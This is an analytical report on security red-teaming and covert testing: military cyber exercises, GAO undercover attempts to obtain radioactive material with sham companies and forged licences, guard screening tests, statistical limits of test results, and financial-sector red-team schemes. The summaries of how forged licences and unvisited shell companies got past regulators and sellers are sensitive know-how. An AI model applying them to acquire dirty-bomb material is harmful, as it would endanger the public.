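Early in February 1998, eight months after the exercise, Air Force analysts in San Antonio noticed a pattern of real break-ins to the department's systems that seemed to come from Harvard and other universities. The investigation was code-named Solar Sunrise. By 25 February the FBI knew of at least 11 compromised military systems, according to the National Security Archive (2023).

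The timing alarmed officials because the United States was sending about 2,000 marines to the Persian Gulf over Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors. Investigators had also traced some of the traffic to an internet company in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq. Hamre told President Clinton that these might be the first shots of a cyber war. On 26 February the FBI served warrants on two 16-year-old boys in California, who had been guided by a teenager in Israel.

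The 1999 briefing says Solar Sunrise "confirmed" the findings of Eligible Receiver. Hamre also said, "Everything we learned in Eligible Receiver, we relearned in Solar Sunrise." The briefing came from the Joint Staff, which had run the exercise, but the facts of the case support much of its claim. The boys used a known flaw in the Solaris operating system. Administrators had been told in December to repair it, but many hadn't. Investigators needed nine court orders to follow the trail, and for more than three weeks they didn't know whether the intruders were schoolboys or a hostile government.

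The boys entered only unclassified systems and did no serious damage, so the case did not confirm that hackers could cripple the armed forces. Smith considered them a nuisance. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, was more worried because they had reached the logistics, administrative and accounting systems that the military needed to send forces abroad. They had shown that a stranger could get into those systems, but not how sabotage would affect a deployment.

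Detection also went better than in the exercise, at least in the Air Force, where analysts spotted the pattern early. The Air Force had been one of the first services to install intrusion detection software.

### From a task force to Cyber Command

Minihan had tried to interest Hamre in information warfare a few weeks before Eligible Receiver. According to Kaplan, Hamre replied, "Ken, you're giving me a headache." After the exercise, Campbell told a room of senior officers that the department was defenceless, and Sare presented photographs of discarded password lists and recordings of officers reading out their passwords. Sare had also planned to say that his team had cracked the password of the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, but Minihan made him cut this to avoid annoying a four-star general. Hamre asked who was in charge of fixing the problem, and nobody could tell him.

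The Pentagon answered his question in December 1998 by creating the Joint Task Force–Computer Network Defense, with Campbell in command. After several changes of name and mission, the task force became part of Cyber Command in 2010. Cyber Command became a combatant command in its own right in 2018. FCW's *The 20-year climb to an elevated CyberCom* (2017) called this a "convoluted journey" that began with the exercise, and Martelle writes that the exercise led "directly" to Cyber Command.

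The problem was well known before 1997. In 1994 an official commission called the security of computer networks the major security challenge of the decade, and the Defense Science Board said the department was spending far too little on it. All three services set up information warfare units between 1993 and 1995. Warner's *US Cyber Command's First Decade* cites further warnings in 1996 from the Defense Science Board and Congress's auditors. The new alert levels for computer networks that the department introduced after the exercise were already being planned before it.

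Those warnings had not led the department to put anyone in charge of defending its networks. The exercise seems to have done so by persuading senior officers and officials who had ignored written reports. It also helped to make network defence a job for the operations staff, who run wars, as well as the technical staff. Leaving the job to the technical staff might have achieved little, judging by a separate programme that the department's chief information officer launched in January 1998 to coordinate network security across the services. It had approval for at least 30 staff, but by 2001 it had never had more than 16.

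It is difficult to say how much credit the exercise deserves for the task force, because the real Solar Sunrise intrusions also took place before the task force was created, ten months earlier. Pentagon officials described the exercise and the intrusions as a "one-two punch". Another long series of intrusions, known as Moonlight Maze, came to light in 1998. Without Eligible Receiver, the department would probably still have created some joint organisation, but later. The case for crediting the exercise with Cyber Command is weaker, because twelve more years of attacks and reorganisations came in between.

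Improving everyday security took longer than setting up a headquarters. In 1999 Air Force investigators studied the previous year's most serious break-ins, in which intruders had gained full control of a computer. Most had succeeded because someone had not followed security rules or acted on a warning. The investigators could definitely classify only 13% of the break-ins as unpreventable.

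## Undercover tests by congressional investigators

As an arm of Congress, GAO does not ask permission from the agencies it tests, whereas the NSA's red team needed the Defense Secretary's written consent in 1997. GAO's undercover investigators have posed as company officers and ordinary visitors to try to get radioactive material or weapons past federal controls, and they have often succeeded. They usually make only a few attempts, so they can show that a gap exists but not how often an attacker would get through it.

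### Testing without the agency's knowledge

A congressional committee usually asks for the test, and GAO chooses the method. The NRC learned of three tests of its system for licensing radioactive material only after investigators had obtained offers or deliveries of the material.

Gregory Kutz, who led GAO's special investigations, told senators that his staff used only publicly available information, hardware and software, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Dirty Bomb Vulnerabilities* (2007). Like the NSA team's limits in 1997, this rule makes a success harder to dismiss. But the investigators knew more than most people because they had studied GAO's earlier reports on nuclear security, and one had taken a course for radiation safety officers.

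GAO is independent of the NRC but has some stake in the results. In 2003 it warned that terrorists might exploit weaknesses in the licensing system. When it tested the NRC's fixes in 2007, a successful deception would also show that its warning had been right.

### Forged papers at two borders

In 2005 two teams of investigators drove radioactive material into the United States at the same time, one across the northern border and one across the southern. They had bought it from a commercial supplier in the name of a fictitious company. According to GAO's *Border Security*, the radiation detectors at both crossings worked properly. Officers stopped and inspected both vehicles, but let them in after the investigators showed counterfeit shipping papers and a counterfeit NRC document. Security Systems News' *GAO investigators successfully get radioactive material through U.S. borders* reported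 that the officers never questioned the papers.

If GAO had tested only the detectors, it would have recorded two passes. Because it also tested the inspection that followed, it found that an alarm did little good if a forged document could satisfy the inspectors.

GAO said the material was enough for two dirty bombs, which use ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. Its written report attributed this judgement to NIST officials. GAO's *Border Security* (2006), a testimony it later reissued, clarified that GAO had determined the amount after consulting an outside expert. Either way, "enough" was a judgement about how much contamination would do serious harm, which GAO and the NRC have disagreed about ever since.

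The border agency changed its procedures, but GAO found in 2008 and again in 2018 that it had not properly carried out the changes.

### A licence in 28 days

The NRC issues licences for radioactive material in some states, and the others, called agreement states, issue their own. Regulators sort quantities of the material into five categories, with category 1 the most dangerous. Handling an unshielded category 3 quantity could cause permanent injury after several hours, and a category 2 quantity could do so within minutes or hours.

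In February 2007 GAO applied for one licence from the NRC and another from Maryland, an agreement state, in the names of companies that existed only on paper. *Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007), testimony to Congress, reports that the NRC's examiner telephoned about some deficiencies, accepted the corrections and approved the licence. The process took 28 days. Guidance issued two months earlier suggested checks such as searching for the company on the internet, but examiners could skip them if they saw nothing suspicious. Kutz thought a search would have exposed the company.

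The investigators altered the licence to remove its limit on quantity and sent copies to two suppliers of gauges used on construction sites. Both offered to sell, and one offered twice as many gauges as the investigators had requested. Together the orders would have just reached category 3. GAO bought nothing, partly because it had nowhere safe to store the material.

Maryland's examiner said she would visit the company's premises before granting a licence. There were no premises, so GAO withdrew the application.

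The NRC suspended its licensing programme when it heard the results and issued new guidance within two weeks. It had taken more than three years to act on GAO's 2003 written warning, and Kutz believed officials took the undercover test more seriously. The new guidance required a visit to the company or a face-to-face meeting at an NRC office. John Cooney, the investigator who had dealt with the examiner, was confident he could have got through a meeting. Edward McGaffigan, an NRC commissioner, doubted it but acknowledged that this was "an experiment that was not done".

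### Three empty premises

By 2015 the NRC was telling regulators to visit every applicant they did not know. GAO therefore rented premises for three fictitious companies and applied to one NRC office and two agreement states. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), the investigators left the premises vacant and did not try to make them look like working businesses.

Two of the three regulators refused a licence because they found the safety facilities inadequate and the applications incomplete. The third handed over a licence at the end of the visit. GAO used it to order a category 3 source from one company, then altered the licence and ordered another source from a second company. Both companies were ready to deliver, and the two sources together would have made a category 2 quantity. Again, GAO did not complete the purchases.

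The refusals are weaker evidence of good security than they look, because the regulators that refused had visited and found empty rooms, which a group with more money could have furnished. However, the regulator that was deceived had seen similarly empty premises.

White (2016), writing for the NRC, blamed the failure on licensing staff who had not completed the required steps, and maintained that the existing regulations were adequate. The NRC and the states retrained their staff. This was a sensible response to the licensing failure, but it would not have stopped investigators who already had a licence from altering it and using it with two sellers, because no examiner was involved in either sale.

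### Two deliveries

In its next test, GAO approached sellers without applying for a licence. According to the NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*, GAO created five shell companies in four agreement states from 2020, with websites but no premises. Two American sellers accepted forged licences, took payment and shipped category 3 quantities of radioactive material. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) includes photographs from November 2021 and March 2022 that show the packages had arrived. An investigator inspected the outside of each package, refused delivery and sent it back.

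White had reassured the public in 2016 that GAO "never actually obtained radioactive material". The deliveries showed that a seller would complete a sale, although the shipper kept control of the packages throughout.

The NRC adds that a third order failed because the licence was found to be fraudulent. This was probably a foreign order that GAO describes in an appendix. The seller checked the licence with the state regulator, although American rules did not require this. The regulator recognised the forgery and alerted the FBI, which contacted GAO. The investigators only had to abandon the order, but a real buyer might have been arrested.

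GAO had wanted that shipment to pass through customs, to test whether the border agency had corrected the faults reported in 2018. It dropped this part of the investigation because some foreign sellers referred it to American subsidiaries, whose goods would not cross a border, and others would not use the shipper that GAO had vetted for safety. The investigation therefore provides no evidence about the border agency's new procedures.

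### How dangerous was the material?

The NRC disputes how much GAO's deception of examiners and sellers matters, but has never denied that it happened. In a statement on the first licence test, the NRC (2007) said that a bomb made from the gauges would expose people to about as much radiation as a CAT scan of the chest and stomach. McGaffigan told the senators that a terrorist would also have to dismantle the gauges without receiving a serious dose and then find a way to spread the material. He said that a sham company trying to buy a category 1 or 2 source would be caught "instantly".

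Gene Aloise, a GAO director, replied that arguing about the amount was like asking "how many sticks of dynamite it takes to make a car bomb". Once the emergency services' radiation detectors went off, officials would have to clear the area and close businesses before they knew what they were dealing with. GAO cared mainly about the economic damage and the panic.

McGaffigan thought that officials could prevent much of the panic. He cited TOPOFF II, a government exercise involving an imaginary bomb in Seattle at least 1,000 times larger than anything GAO could have built. In the exercise, the mayor followed federal safety guidelines, closed only a small area and sent the rest of the city back to work. This shows that a mayor with good advice can make a sensible decision in an exercise, but it is weak evidence that frightened residents would go back to their offices.

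An accident at the University of Washington in May 2019 strengthened GAO's case on cost. It involved less than a category 3 quantity of radioactive material and led to $156 million in cleanup and other costs. The CAT-scan comparison applied only to the gauges ordered in 2007. Those orders barely reached the lower limit of category 3, while the two orders in 2015 came to about 20 times that limit.

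The NRC is probably right that few people would die of radiation from a bomb of this size, and GAO is probably right that the damage could still be very costly. They disagree mainly about which harms security rules should prevent, and undercover purchases can't settle that. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Terrorism* recommended that the NRC also consider economic damage and deaths during evacuations. The NRC replied in its 2025 *Actions to Address Priority Open U.S. Government Accountability Office Recommendations* that its policy is still based on health effects.

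### What the NRC has changed

The NRC has tightened the rules for obtaining a licence much more than those for using one. Since 2019 its guidance has required regulators to visit every unknown applicant in person and ask about security. GAO accepts that this meets one of the three recommendations it made in 2016. Sellers of category 1 and 2 quantities must also verify the buyer's licence with the regulator or through an online system.

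Sellers of category 3 quantities must check that the buyer has a suitable licence, but need not confirm it with the regulator. In 2022, GAO asked the NRC to require this confirmation immediately. The NRC agreed with the aim but wanted to follow its normal rulemaking process. It argued that immediate requirements could disrupt medical, academic and industrial work, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC and GAO seem to clash on urgency of “dirty bomb” danger*.

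The NRC drafted a rule through its normal process, but the commissioners split two to two on it in March 2024, and the agency dropped it the following month. Its staff have instead worked on features such as QR codes that would make licences harder to forge. They postponed the tests in favour of other work and now expect to finish in early 2027. As of March 2026, GAO listed both of its 2022 recommendations as open.

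According to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), the NRC had carried out every recommendation that GAO made to it five years earlier, compared with 77% across the government. But it had not acted on 11 of the 18 recommendations about dirty bombs that GAO made between 2012 and 2024, while the border agency had carried out almost all of those GAO made to it.

In May 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a "standard general licence" for portable gauges. Instead of applying for an individual licence, companies would register, pay a fee and certify that they understood the rules. GAO tried to buy construction gauges of this kind in 2007, and visits to applicants have been the most successful defence in its tests. The proposal would save legitimate companies time, but if the NRC does not keep some way of checking that a company exists, it could again become easier to obtain gauges through a fake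 one.

### A route, but not a rate

The two deliveries prove that a buyer with a forged licence could obtain category 3 material in 2021 and 2022. One success is enough to show this. GAO chose the sellers itself, which does not weaken this finding but would greatly affect any estimate of how many American sellers would have accepted the forgery.

GAO obtained a licence with two of the five applications it made in its 2007 and 2015 tests. This is not a reliable success rate, because the rules changed between the tests and GAO chose the two states in the 2007 test partly because they were close to Washington. GAO also sent 15 fictitious applications to health-insurance marketplaces, and warned that the results were illustrative and could not be generalised.

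Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each application had a one-in-three chance of success, three independent applications would produce at least one licence 70% of the time. But a refused application might prompt the regulator to warn other regulators, which could make later attempts harder.

The tests also do not show whether a real group would choose this route. In April 2019 a technician in Arizona stole three radioactive devices from his workplace. According to a court filing, he meant to release the material at a shopping mall, but police arrested him first. He needed no sham company because he already had access, and GAO's licence tests do not cover theft by employees. Cooney also pointed out in 2007 that forged NRC licences might already be in use undetected.

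GAO accepts limits that a terrorist would not. Its investigators do not use violence, and they gave up a purchase when they could not guarantee that a vetted shipper would keep control of the material. They have not tried to buy a category 1 or 2 source in a single order, so McGaffigan's claim about those sales remains untested. The investigators also had an advantage, because they did not have to fear prison, which might deter some real buyers. GAO leaves sensitive findings out of its public reports, so outsiders cannot fully judge how difficult a deception was.

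### Guards at federal buildings

Tests of building guards can come closer to measuring a failure rate because they are easy to repeat. The Federal Protective Service oversees about 13,000 contract guards who screen visitors to federal buildings. In 27 tests at 14 of these buildings in early 2024, GAO investigators tried to carry in a baton, pepper spray or a multi-purpose tool with a knife. GAO reported that the guards found the item 14 times and missed it 13 times.

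GAO selected the buildings, so those 27 tests alone would not represent the whole country. But it also analysed nearly 500 covert tests by the Federal Protective Service, in which guards missed prohibited items about half the time. The service, like the TSA's local testers, had an interest in better scores, yet its results were no better than GAO's. This agreement makes both sets of results more convincing.

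After GAO criticised the guard programme in July 2009, the service ran 53 tests in six regions. GAO's *Homeland Security* reports that some guards failed to identify items such as guns and knives in more than half of these tests. That rate is similar to the later one, which suggests little progress in 15 years, although the items were different and missing pepper spray is less serious than missing a gun.

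FEDagent's *New Scrutiny on Protecting Federal Buildings* reported that the service's director, Kris Cline, told Congress that fixing the problem was a big priority. He did not argue that the 2024 tests were unfair. In September 2025 the House voted 402–0 for a bill that would make the service collect and analyse test results in a standard way. The bill would also make guard companies retrain anyone who failed, according to Government Executive (2025).

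GAO has since tested medical facilities run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. Government Executive (2026) reported that investigators got into areas closed to the public, such as offices and treatment rooms, at eight of 16 facilities. In 26 other tests, an investigator drank in a waiting room from a bottle that appeared to contain alcohol, and in 25 of them staff did not notice or respond. Guards were nearby in more than a quarter of those 25 cases. Staff failed the drinking tests more often, but some employees may have seen the bottle and decided to leave a quiet drinker alone. Entering a treatment room is better evidence of a security weakness, because someone who wanted to steal drugs or hurt a patient could get in the same way.

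## What a pass and a failure each prove

GAO's two deliveries of radioactive material proved that a forged licence could work. The failed order proved much less, since another seller might not have checked the licence. McGraw (2006) made the same point in *Beyond the Badness-ometer* about automated break-in tests of software, which he called badness-ometers with a scale from "Deep Trouble" to "Who Knows".

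### Why no test can prove a site secure

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, sets out the argument in full in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016). He starts from the idea that people who ask for security want something bad not to happen in the future. One break-in shows that they don't have security, but no number of years or failed attacks can show that they do, because a break-in may still come later. Herley had used a password of six lowercase characters at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, which doesn't show that nobody will guess it tomorrow.

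Herley's main conclusion is narrower and concerns claims of the form "you must do X to be secure". To refute one, somebody would have to find a site that is secure without X, but nobody can observe that a site is secure. Evidence can therefore justify adding a defensive measure but never removing one. Guards who lose a mock attack can use the result to ask for a higher fence, but winning the next ten without it wouldn't prove that the fence is unnecessary. Herley thinks this is why security measures pile up and nobody can say which matter most.

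One way to make security testable is to replace "secure" with a list of goals that people can check. The NRC does this with its design basis threat, which describes the attackers a plant's guards must be able to defeat, and an exercise can show whether they did. But someone still has to claim that the list covers enough, and an attacker can refute that claim by using a method the list omits, such as a drone. Mathematical proofs of security have a similar limit because they assume that an attacker cannot do certain things.

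Herley advises stating the conditions under which a defence should make a visible difference. Nobody can test the claim that a site is secure, but one lost exercise could refute the claim that "these guards will stop six attackers on foot on any night this year". A general who reads that the guards passed also knows what kind of attack they were tested against.

### Proof and confidence

Spring, Moore and Pym (2017), in *Practicing a Science of Security*, object to the standard of proof behind this kind of reasoning. They were responding to a broader argument by Herley and a colleague that security researchers should try harder to refute their own claims. They think that argument relies on an outdated philosophy of science. Meteorologists cannot create hurricanes on demand, but they learn about them by combining many kinds of observation, and security researchers can do the same with case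 studies, experiments and models. Spring and colleagues also argue that refuting evidence is definitive only for claims precise enough to behave like sentences in formal logic, and few useful claims about security are that precise.

Herley's central point still holds, because no record of failed attacks can rule out a later success. But an official deciding whether to store uranium at a site needs to know how confident to be in its security, and failed attacks can raise that confidence. McGraw went too far when he wrote that owners whose software passes such tests learn only that it passed. He was nearly right about the tools he had in mind, which try a standard set of attacks on unusual software. He thought much better of break-in tests on ordinary networks, where testers know what a correct set-up looks like.

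How much a pass should raise confidence depends partly on how much the testers examined. *Missing data as data*, an article on statistics, gives the example of burglary. If 99% of a city's people report no burglaries, burglary there must be rare, but the same report from only 10% of them is much weaker evidence. A pass from a red team that had time to try only two doors out of twenty is similarly weak evidence.

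Testers can also measure how hard they had to work, which gives the owner more information than a pass or failure alone. At a 1996 computer security conference, researchers from Chalmers University in Sweden described asking students to break into a system and recording how long they took. According to the *Conference Report*, the times roughly followed an exponential distribution with an average of four hours. If so, the system would survive a one-hour test 78% of the time and an eight-hour test only 14% of the time, so two honest testers could report opposite results for the same system.

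### A worked example

An official can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how much a test result should change their mind. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the official thinks there is a 50% chance that a site could resist an attack by a hostile state. A resistant site passes any test 95% of the time and otherwise fails because of bad luck or a bad ruling. The official first orders a constrained test, in which the attackers have a short time limit and no advanced tools. A vulnerable site passes this test 70% of the time.

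Imagine 200 such sites, half of them resistant. In the constrained test, 95 resistant sites and 70 vulnerable ones pass. Of the 165 that pass, 95 are resistant, or 58%. The formula gives the same answer:

(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70) = 0.58

So a pass raises the official's estimate by only eight percentage points. Five of the 35 sites that fail are resistant, so a failure lowers the estimate to 14%.

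| Test | Chance that a vulnerable site passes | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 70% | 58% | 14% |
| Demanding | 20% | 83% | 6% |
| Leaked to the guards | 95% | 50% | 50% |

The resistant site does equally well in all three tests. A pass is informative when vulnerable sites would probably have failed the same test. If the guards have seen the plan and vulnerable sites pass as often as resistant ones, the official learns nothing from a pass or a failure.

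Even the possibility of a leak makes a pass weaker evidence. If there is a one-in-five chance that somebody leaked the demanding test, a vulnerable site passes 35% of the time, and a pass raises the estimated probability that the site is secure to 73% instead of 83%.

Repeating an easy test may not help. If each constrained test were an independent chance to find the weakness, five passes in a row would raise the estimate to 82%, almost as high as one pass in the demanding test. But the vulnerable sites that pass may do so because the rules exclude their weak point. For example, a radar might be unable to cope with jamming, and the planners might have banned jamming. Such sites would do as well as resistant ones however often the official repeated the test, and the estimate would stay at 58%.

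The starting estimate has a large effect too. An official who thinks a site is 10% likely to be resistant should raise that to only 35% after it passes the demanding test. One who starts at 90% should still think the site 60% likely to be resistant after it fails the constrained test. Officials who dismiss a bad result are therefore sometimes being reasonable, but they should be able to explain how they arrived at the 90%.

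### Ten tries and seventy tries

The results of a few tests also depend heavily on luck. Suppose a red team makes ten independent attempts to enter a site and all of them fail. If each attempt had a 26% chance of success, all ten would still fail about 5% of the time. Ten failures therefore cannot rule out a breach rate of up to about 26% at the usual 95% confidence level.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the formula for this limit, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n) for n tries. Their paper is about small medical trials, where doctors may be tempted to call a treatment harmless because none of the first few patients was harmed. In one of their examples, up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug permanently lose some hearing. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none of them loses hearing, the researchers can be 90% confident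 that the rate is below 31%. That result justifies a larger trial but doesn't show that the treatment is safe.

A site would need 59 attempts without a breach to bring the limit down to 5%, and 299 to bring it down to 1%. A nuclear plant that holds one mock attack every three years would take about 175 years to complete 59.

The same caution applies to failures. Airport screeners failed 67 of 70 tests, a figure that government officials confirmed to CNN (*TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*, 2015). *Estimating Instrument Performance* (Lu, 2020), a NIST guide to testing detectors, describes an exact method for such results, called the Clopper-Pearson method. Applied to the airport tests, it puts the true failure rate between about 88% and 99%. The simpler method in most textbooks gives an impossible upper limit of slightly above 100%, and Lu warns that it can mislead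 even when the number of tests is fairly large.

Both calculations assume that the tests were independent, but the 70 airport tests probably weren't entirely independent. The inspector general's auditors ran several tests at each of eight airports, where the same few screeners may have repeated the same mistake. A cautious reader might count airports instead of tests. If Roth's office had picked the eight at random, bad results at all of them would imply that at least 69% of the country's airports had the same problem, which is a weaker finding than "88% to 99%" but still alarming.

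### Why the figures don't carry over to another attacker

The 26% limit and the 88–99% range apply only if the same sort of people keep making the same sort of attempt. They account for luck in the sample, but no formula can account for a different sort of attacker when the data include none. If ten raids without jamming all fail against a missile battery, an enemy with a jammer might still succeed every time.

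A red team works through the targets and methods in its instructions, while a terrorist can watch a checkpoint for weeks and use whichever method looks most likely to work. The red team's average success rate over many methods will then underestimate the terrorist's chance of success. It can also overestimate that chance if the testers have skills or equipment that few terrorists could obtain.

At a hearing in November 2015, Representative John Mica compared a leaked failure rate of 75%, reported in 2007, with the new rate of 95%, and pointed out that the TSA had meanwhile grown from 30,000 screeners to 46,000. Luck in the 70 tests from 2015 is unlikely to explain the gap, since 75% is well below the range for those tests. But the comparison shows that screening got worse only if the testers in both sets of tests carried similar items and hid them equally well, and the public doesn't know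 whether they did.

### When a failure misleads

A failure is strong evidence only if a resistant site would probably have passed. In the worked example, failing the demanding test leaves a site with an estimated 6% chance of being resistant, because resistant sites fail only 5% of the time. If the test were so unfair that resistant sites failed 40% of the time, the same failure would leave it with a 33% chance. Herley's asymmetry applies fully to real break-ins. But in most exercises at least part of the attack is imaginary, so somebody has to check how much of their success the attackers earned.

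Controllers sometimes give the attackers access that they haven't gained themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets rules for tests in which hired attackers try to break into banks and other financial firms. The text on Springlex (2025) defines a "leg-up" as assistance or information provided by the control team. A leg-up can save time, because testers with a few weeks may fail to get in where a patient criminal would eventually succeed. If the defence fails after a leg-up, the test shows that the firm's internal defences are weak, but not that an attacker could get in without help. For example, testers given a password might reach the payment system nine times out of ten. If a criminal has a 10% chance of stealing such a password, the whole attack has a 9% chance of succeeding, and a report that leaves out the leg-up makes that chance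 look ten times as high.

A faulty simulation can also produce a false failure, as the American command said happened when it lost its simulated fleet in 2002. Naval Gazing (2018) adds that the exercise was probably the first to use that particular set of linked models, which makes unexpected faults more likely. The National Security Archive (2024) presents the defeat as evidence that American forces were vulnerable to low-tech warfare, but a defeat in a faulty model is not enough to support that conclusion. The sound remedy is to correct the fault and run the attack again, because finding a fault doesn't turn the failure into a pass. Officials who look for faults only after losing will find more of the faults that hurt their side than of those that helped it.

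Insider knowledge is harder to judge. In 2013 a TSA tester with a fake bomb hidden on his body got through a metal detector and a pat-down at Newark. The agency said at the time that its testers often made covert tests "as difficult as possible", according to Fishel and colleagues. If a tester succeeds only because he has read the secret procedures, the checkpoint's failure is weak evidence that an ordinary criminal could get through. It may still be good evidence that a dismissed screener could, or a group that has sent people through the checkpoint to see what the staff do. The significance of the failure therefore depends on whether an outsider could have learned what the tester knew, and how hard that would have been.

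Failures, too, go out of date once somebody repairs the fault. For some years, though, the TSA had weak grounds for dismissing old failures this way. Zenko points to GAO's finding that headquarters neither required local directors to act on the recommendations from covert tests nor recorded whether they had. Where nobody tracks repairs, an old failure is still fairly good evidence of a present weakness.

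In 2015 the TSA argued that the tests had examined one of several layers of security. Peter Neffenger, who then ran the agency, told the hearing at which Roth testified that the auditors had "focused on an element" of the system, the body scanners, and that the system as a whole remained effective. Roth replied that his office had tested the whole checkpoint in real conditions, and that it would be misleading to suggest the results did not reflect aviation security in general.

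Each of them was partly right. Neffenger himself blamed more than the scanners. He said that staff were under pressure to clear passengers quickly and did not fully understand the equipment, and that several procedures for handling alarms were inadequate. Those are faults in the whole checkpoint, as Roth maintained. But the auditors had not tested the security layers outside the checkpoint, such as intelligence work, so their results could not show how often a real plot would succeed.

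The argument that other layers of security make up for a weak one needs evidence that those layers work and would stop the same people. If, again with invented figures, intelligence agencies stop half of all plots and a checkpoint misses 96% of the bombs that reach it, then 48% of plots succeed and the checkpoint stops only 2%. Roth doubted that security could rely so heavily on intelligence. Intelligence had uncovered some plots that screening could not have detected, including the 2006 plan to blow up transatlantic flights with liquid explosives. But the agencies had not known about 17 of the 19 hijackers of September 2001, and the plotters had recruited many of them for that reason.

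## Test designs that remove some of the constraints

Financial regulators have tried to design tests that a weak defence would probably fail. Hired attackers spend months secretly targeting the live computer systems of banks, insurers and exchanges. British regulators have ordered such tests since 2014 under a scheme called CBEST, and the EU now requires them of its largest financial firms. These schemes largely avoid the problems of short deadlines and advance warning, but they do less to limit the tested firm's influence, because the firm hires the attackers and manages the test.

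### A CBEST test from start to finish

Regulators agree on a list of firms to test and notify each one by letter. They can also order a test after a cyber incident, and a firm may volunteer, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*.

Very few of the firm's staff know about the test beforehand. The firm appoints a control group of senior people, usually with only one expert for each system under test. Its members sit at the top of the chain for reporting security incidents, so any alarm the defenders raise reaches someone who knows the attack is a drill. If the group suspects a leak, it must tell the regulator immediately. Under the Bank of England's *CBEST implementation guide*, interviews about how well the firm detects attacks are held only after the attack is over, because the questions might make staff suspicious.

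The regulator and the firm share the choice of targets. The regulator names the services whose failure could harm customers or the financial system. The firm proposes the computer systems that support each service, and the two sides agree what the attackers should try to do to them. A firm therefore can't keep a vital service out of the test, but it could leave its weakest systems off the list. The Bank of England requires the attackers to report a client they suspect of excluding vulnerable systems, warning its security staff about the test or pressing for a favourable report.

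The firm then hires two accredited companies. One spends about ten weeks studying who might attack the firm and what an outsider could learn about it. If this company finds a serious weakness, the firm may repair it immediately. The attackers can then act as though the weakness were still there, so the repair protects customers without making the test easier.

The second company plans the attack and carries it out on live systems. This phase typically takes 14 weeks, including a review of the results, and the whole project takes nine to twelve months. The control group can halt the attack if it fears damage. It can also help the attackers if they are making slow progress and the regulator agrees, but the attackers' report has to mention the help.

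That report goes first to the firm, which removes names and technical details before sending it to the regulator. Everyone then meets to discuss the results, and the attackers say what they think they could have achieved with more time and resources. The firm writes a repair plan, and the regulator tracks the repairs for six to twelve months, or longer if necessary.

Firms do not pass or fail a CBEST test, but the attackers still report how far they got with each planned attack.

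### The European rules

The EU made similar tests compulsory through its Digital Operational Resilience Act. Regulation Tomorrow's *Cybersecurity ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025) explains that covered firms must hold one at least every three years, and that the European Central Bank (ECB) is responsible for the tests of the most significant banks. The European Commission's detailed rules, which took effect in July 2025, also cover the largest insurers, exchanges and payment companies, unless the responsible authority exempts a particular firm.

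The active attack must last at least 12 weeks, not counting preparation. Most of the Pentagon's tests and exercises last one or two weeks. Normally, only the control team, the firm's board, the authority, the attackers and the company that researches likely threats may know about the test.

In exceptional circumstances, when a test cannot otherwise continue, the authority may let the attackers and defenders work together openly. That time counts towards the 12-week minimum, so a test could meet it with a much shorter period of secret attack.

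The firm has more say over the targets than in Britain. It chooses which of its critical functions to include, but it must explain why it left out the others, and the authority must approve the list. The head of the control team then selects at least three attack scenarios from those the research company proposes. All but one must imitate known threats. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a handbook for running these tests, calls the exception "scenario-X". In that scenario, the attackers can try methods that experts expect but nobody has used yet, which a test based only on past attacks would miss.

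An official called the test manager follows each test and can refuse to recognise it if someone cheats or the secret gets out. If the defenders notice the attackers, the control team steps in to stop them from calling the police or other outsiders, and looks for a way to continue in secret. This avoids a false alarm that could do harm, but the test then can't fully show how the staff would have handled the later stages of a crisis.

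After the attack, the defenders write their own account of what they saw. Both sides then replay the attack to help them work out why the defenders missed something.

### What 13 British tests found

Until 2023, British regulators shared CBEST results only with the firms that took part, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023). They now publish a summary that doesn't name the firms. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests in which the attackers used 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per test. These figures don't show how many attempts failed or how many firms would have lost control of a vital service.

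Most of the weaknesses were ordinary. Some firms had missing security updates or weak passwords, and some staff kept passwords in spreadsheets or shared folders. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling. The NSA's red team had exploited similar trust in 1997.

Financial Institutions News' *Regulators publish cyber findings for 2024* (2024) also reported continued gaps in basic defences the year before. This suggests that the problems are common among large financial firms, even ten years after CBEST began. It doesn't prove that firms ignored their results, since the regulators may have tested different firms each year.

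The firms rated themselves more favourably in a related exercise, where they scored their own ability to gather and use information about attackers. On average, they beat their targets in every area. Both results can be true, because a firm can know a lot about criminal groups and still have weak passwords. But a regulator who relied on self-assessment would have had a much more reassuring picture.

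If attackers with 14 weeks and some help succeed at something in nearly every firm, their success does little to distinguish good firms from bad ones. It is more useful to know how far they got, how much help they needed and when the defenders noticed them.

### Five months inside an American agency

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can look for weaknesses in federal computer systems without asking or warning the organisations that run them. In 2023, its red team used this power to test a large, unnamed civilian government organisation as part of a programme called SILENTSHIELD (CISA, 2024). The test lasted about eight months, and for the first five the team imitated a hostile state without the security staff's knowledge.

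The team got in through a web server that lacked a security update and, separately, by tricking an employee with an e-mail. It then found a file of administrators' passwords that a former employee had left behind. The passwords for two of the accounts it used had not changed in more than eight years. The team took control of the organisation's main network and used links between networks to reach other government organisations. CISA noted that ordinary tests rarely examine such links, partly because different organisations own the networks.

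After five months, the red team told the organisation's security centre what it had been doing. CISA considers the red team undetected until then, although the defenders had seen parts of the attack. Their software had blocked several of the red team's tools, but staff did not always review the alerts. System administrators had spent weeks investigating strange activity on some servers, but the security centre knew nothing about it, and the defenders' separate teams never combined their evidence.

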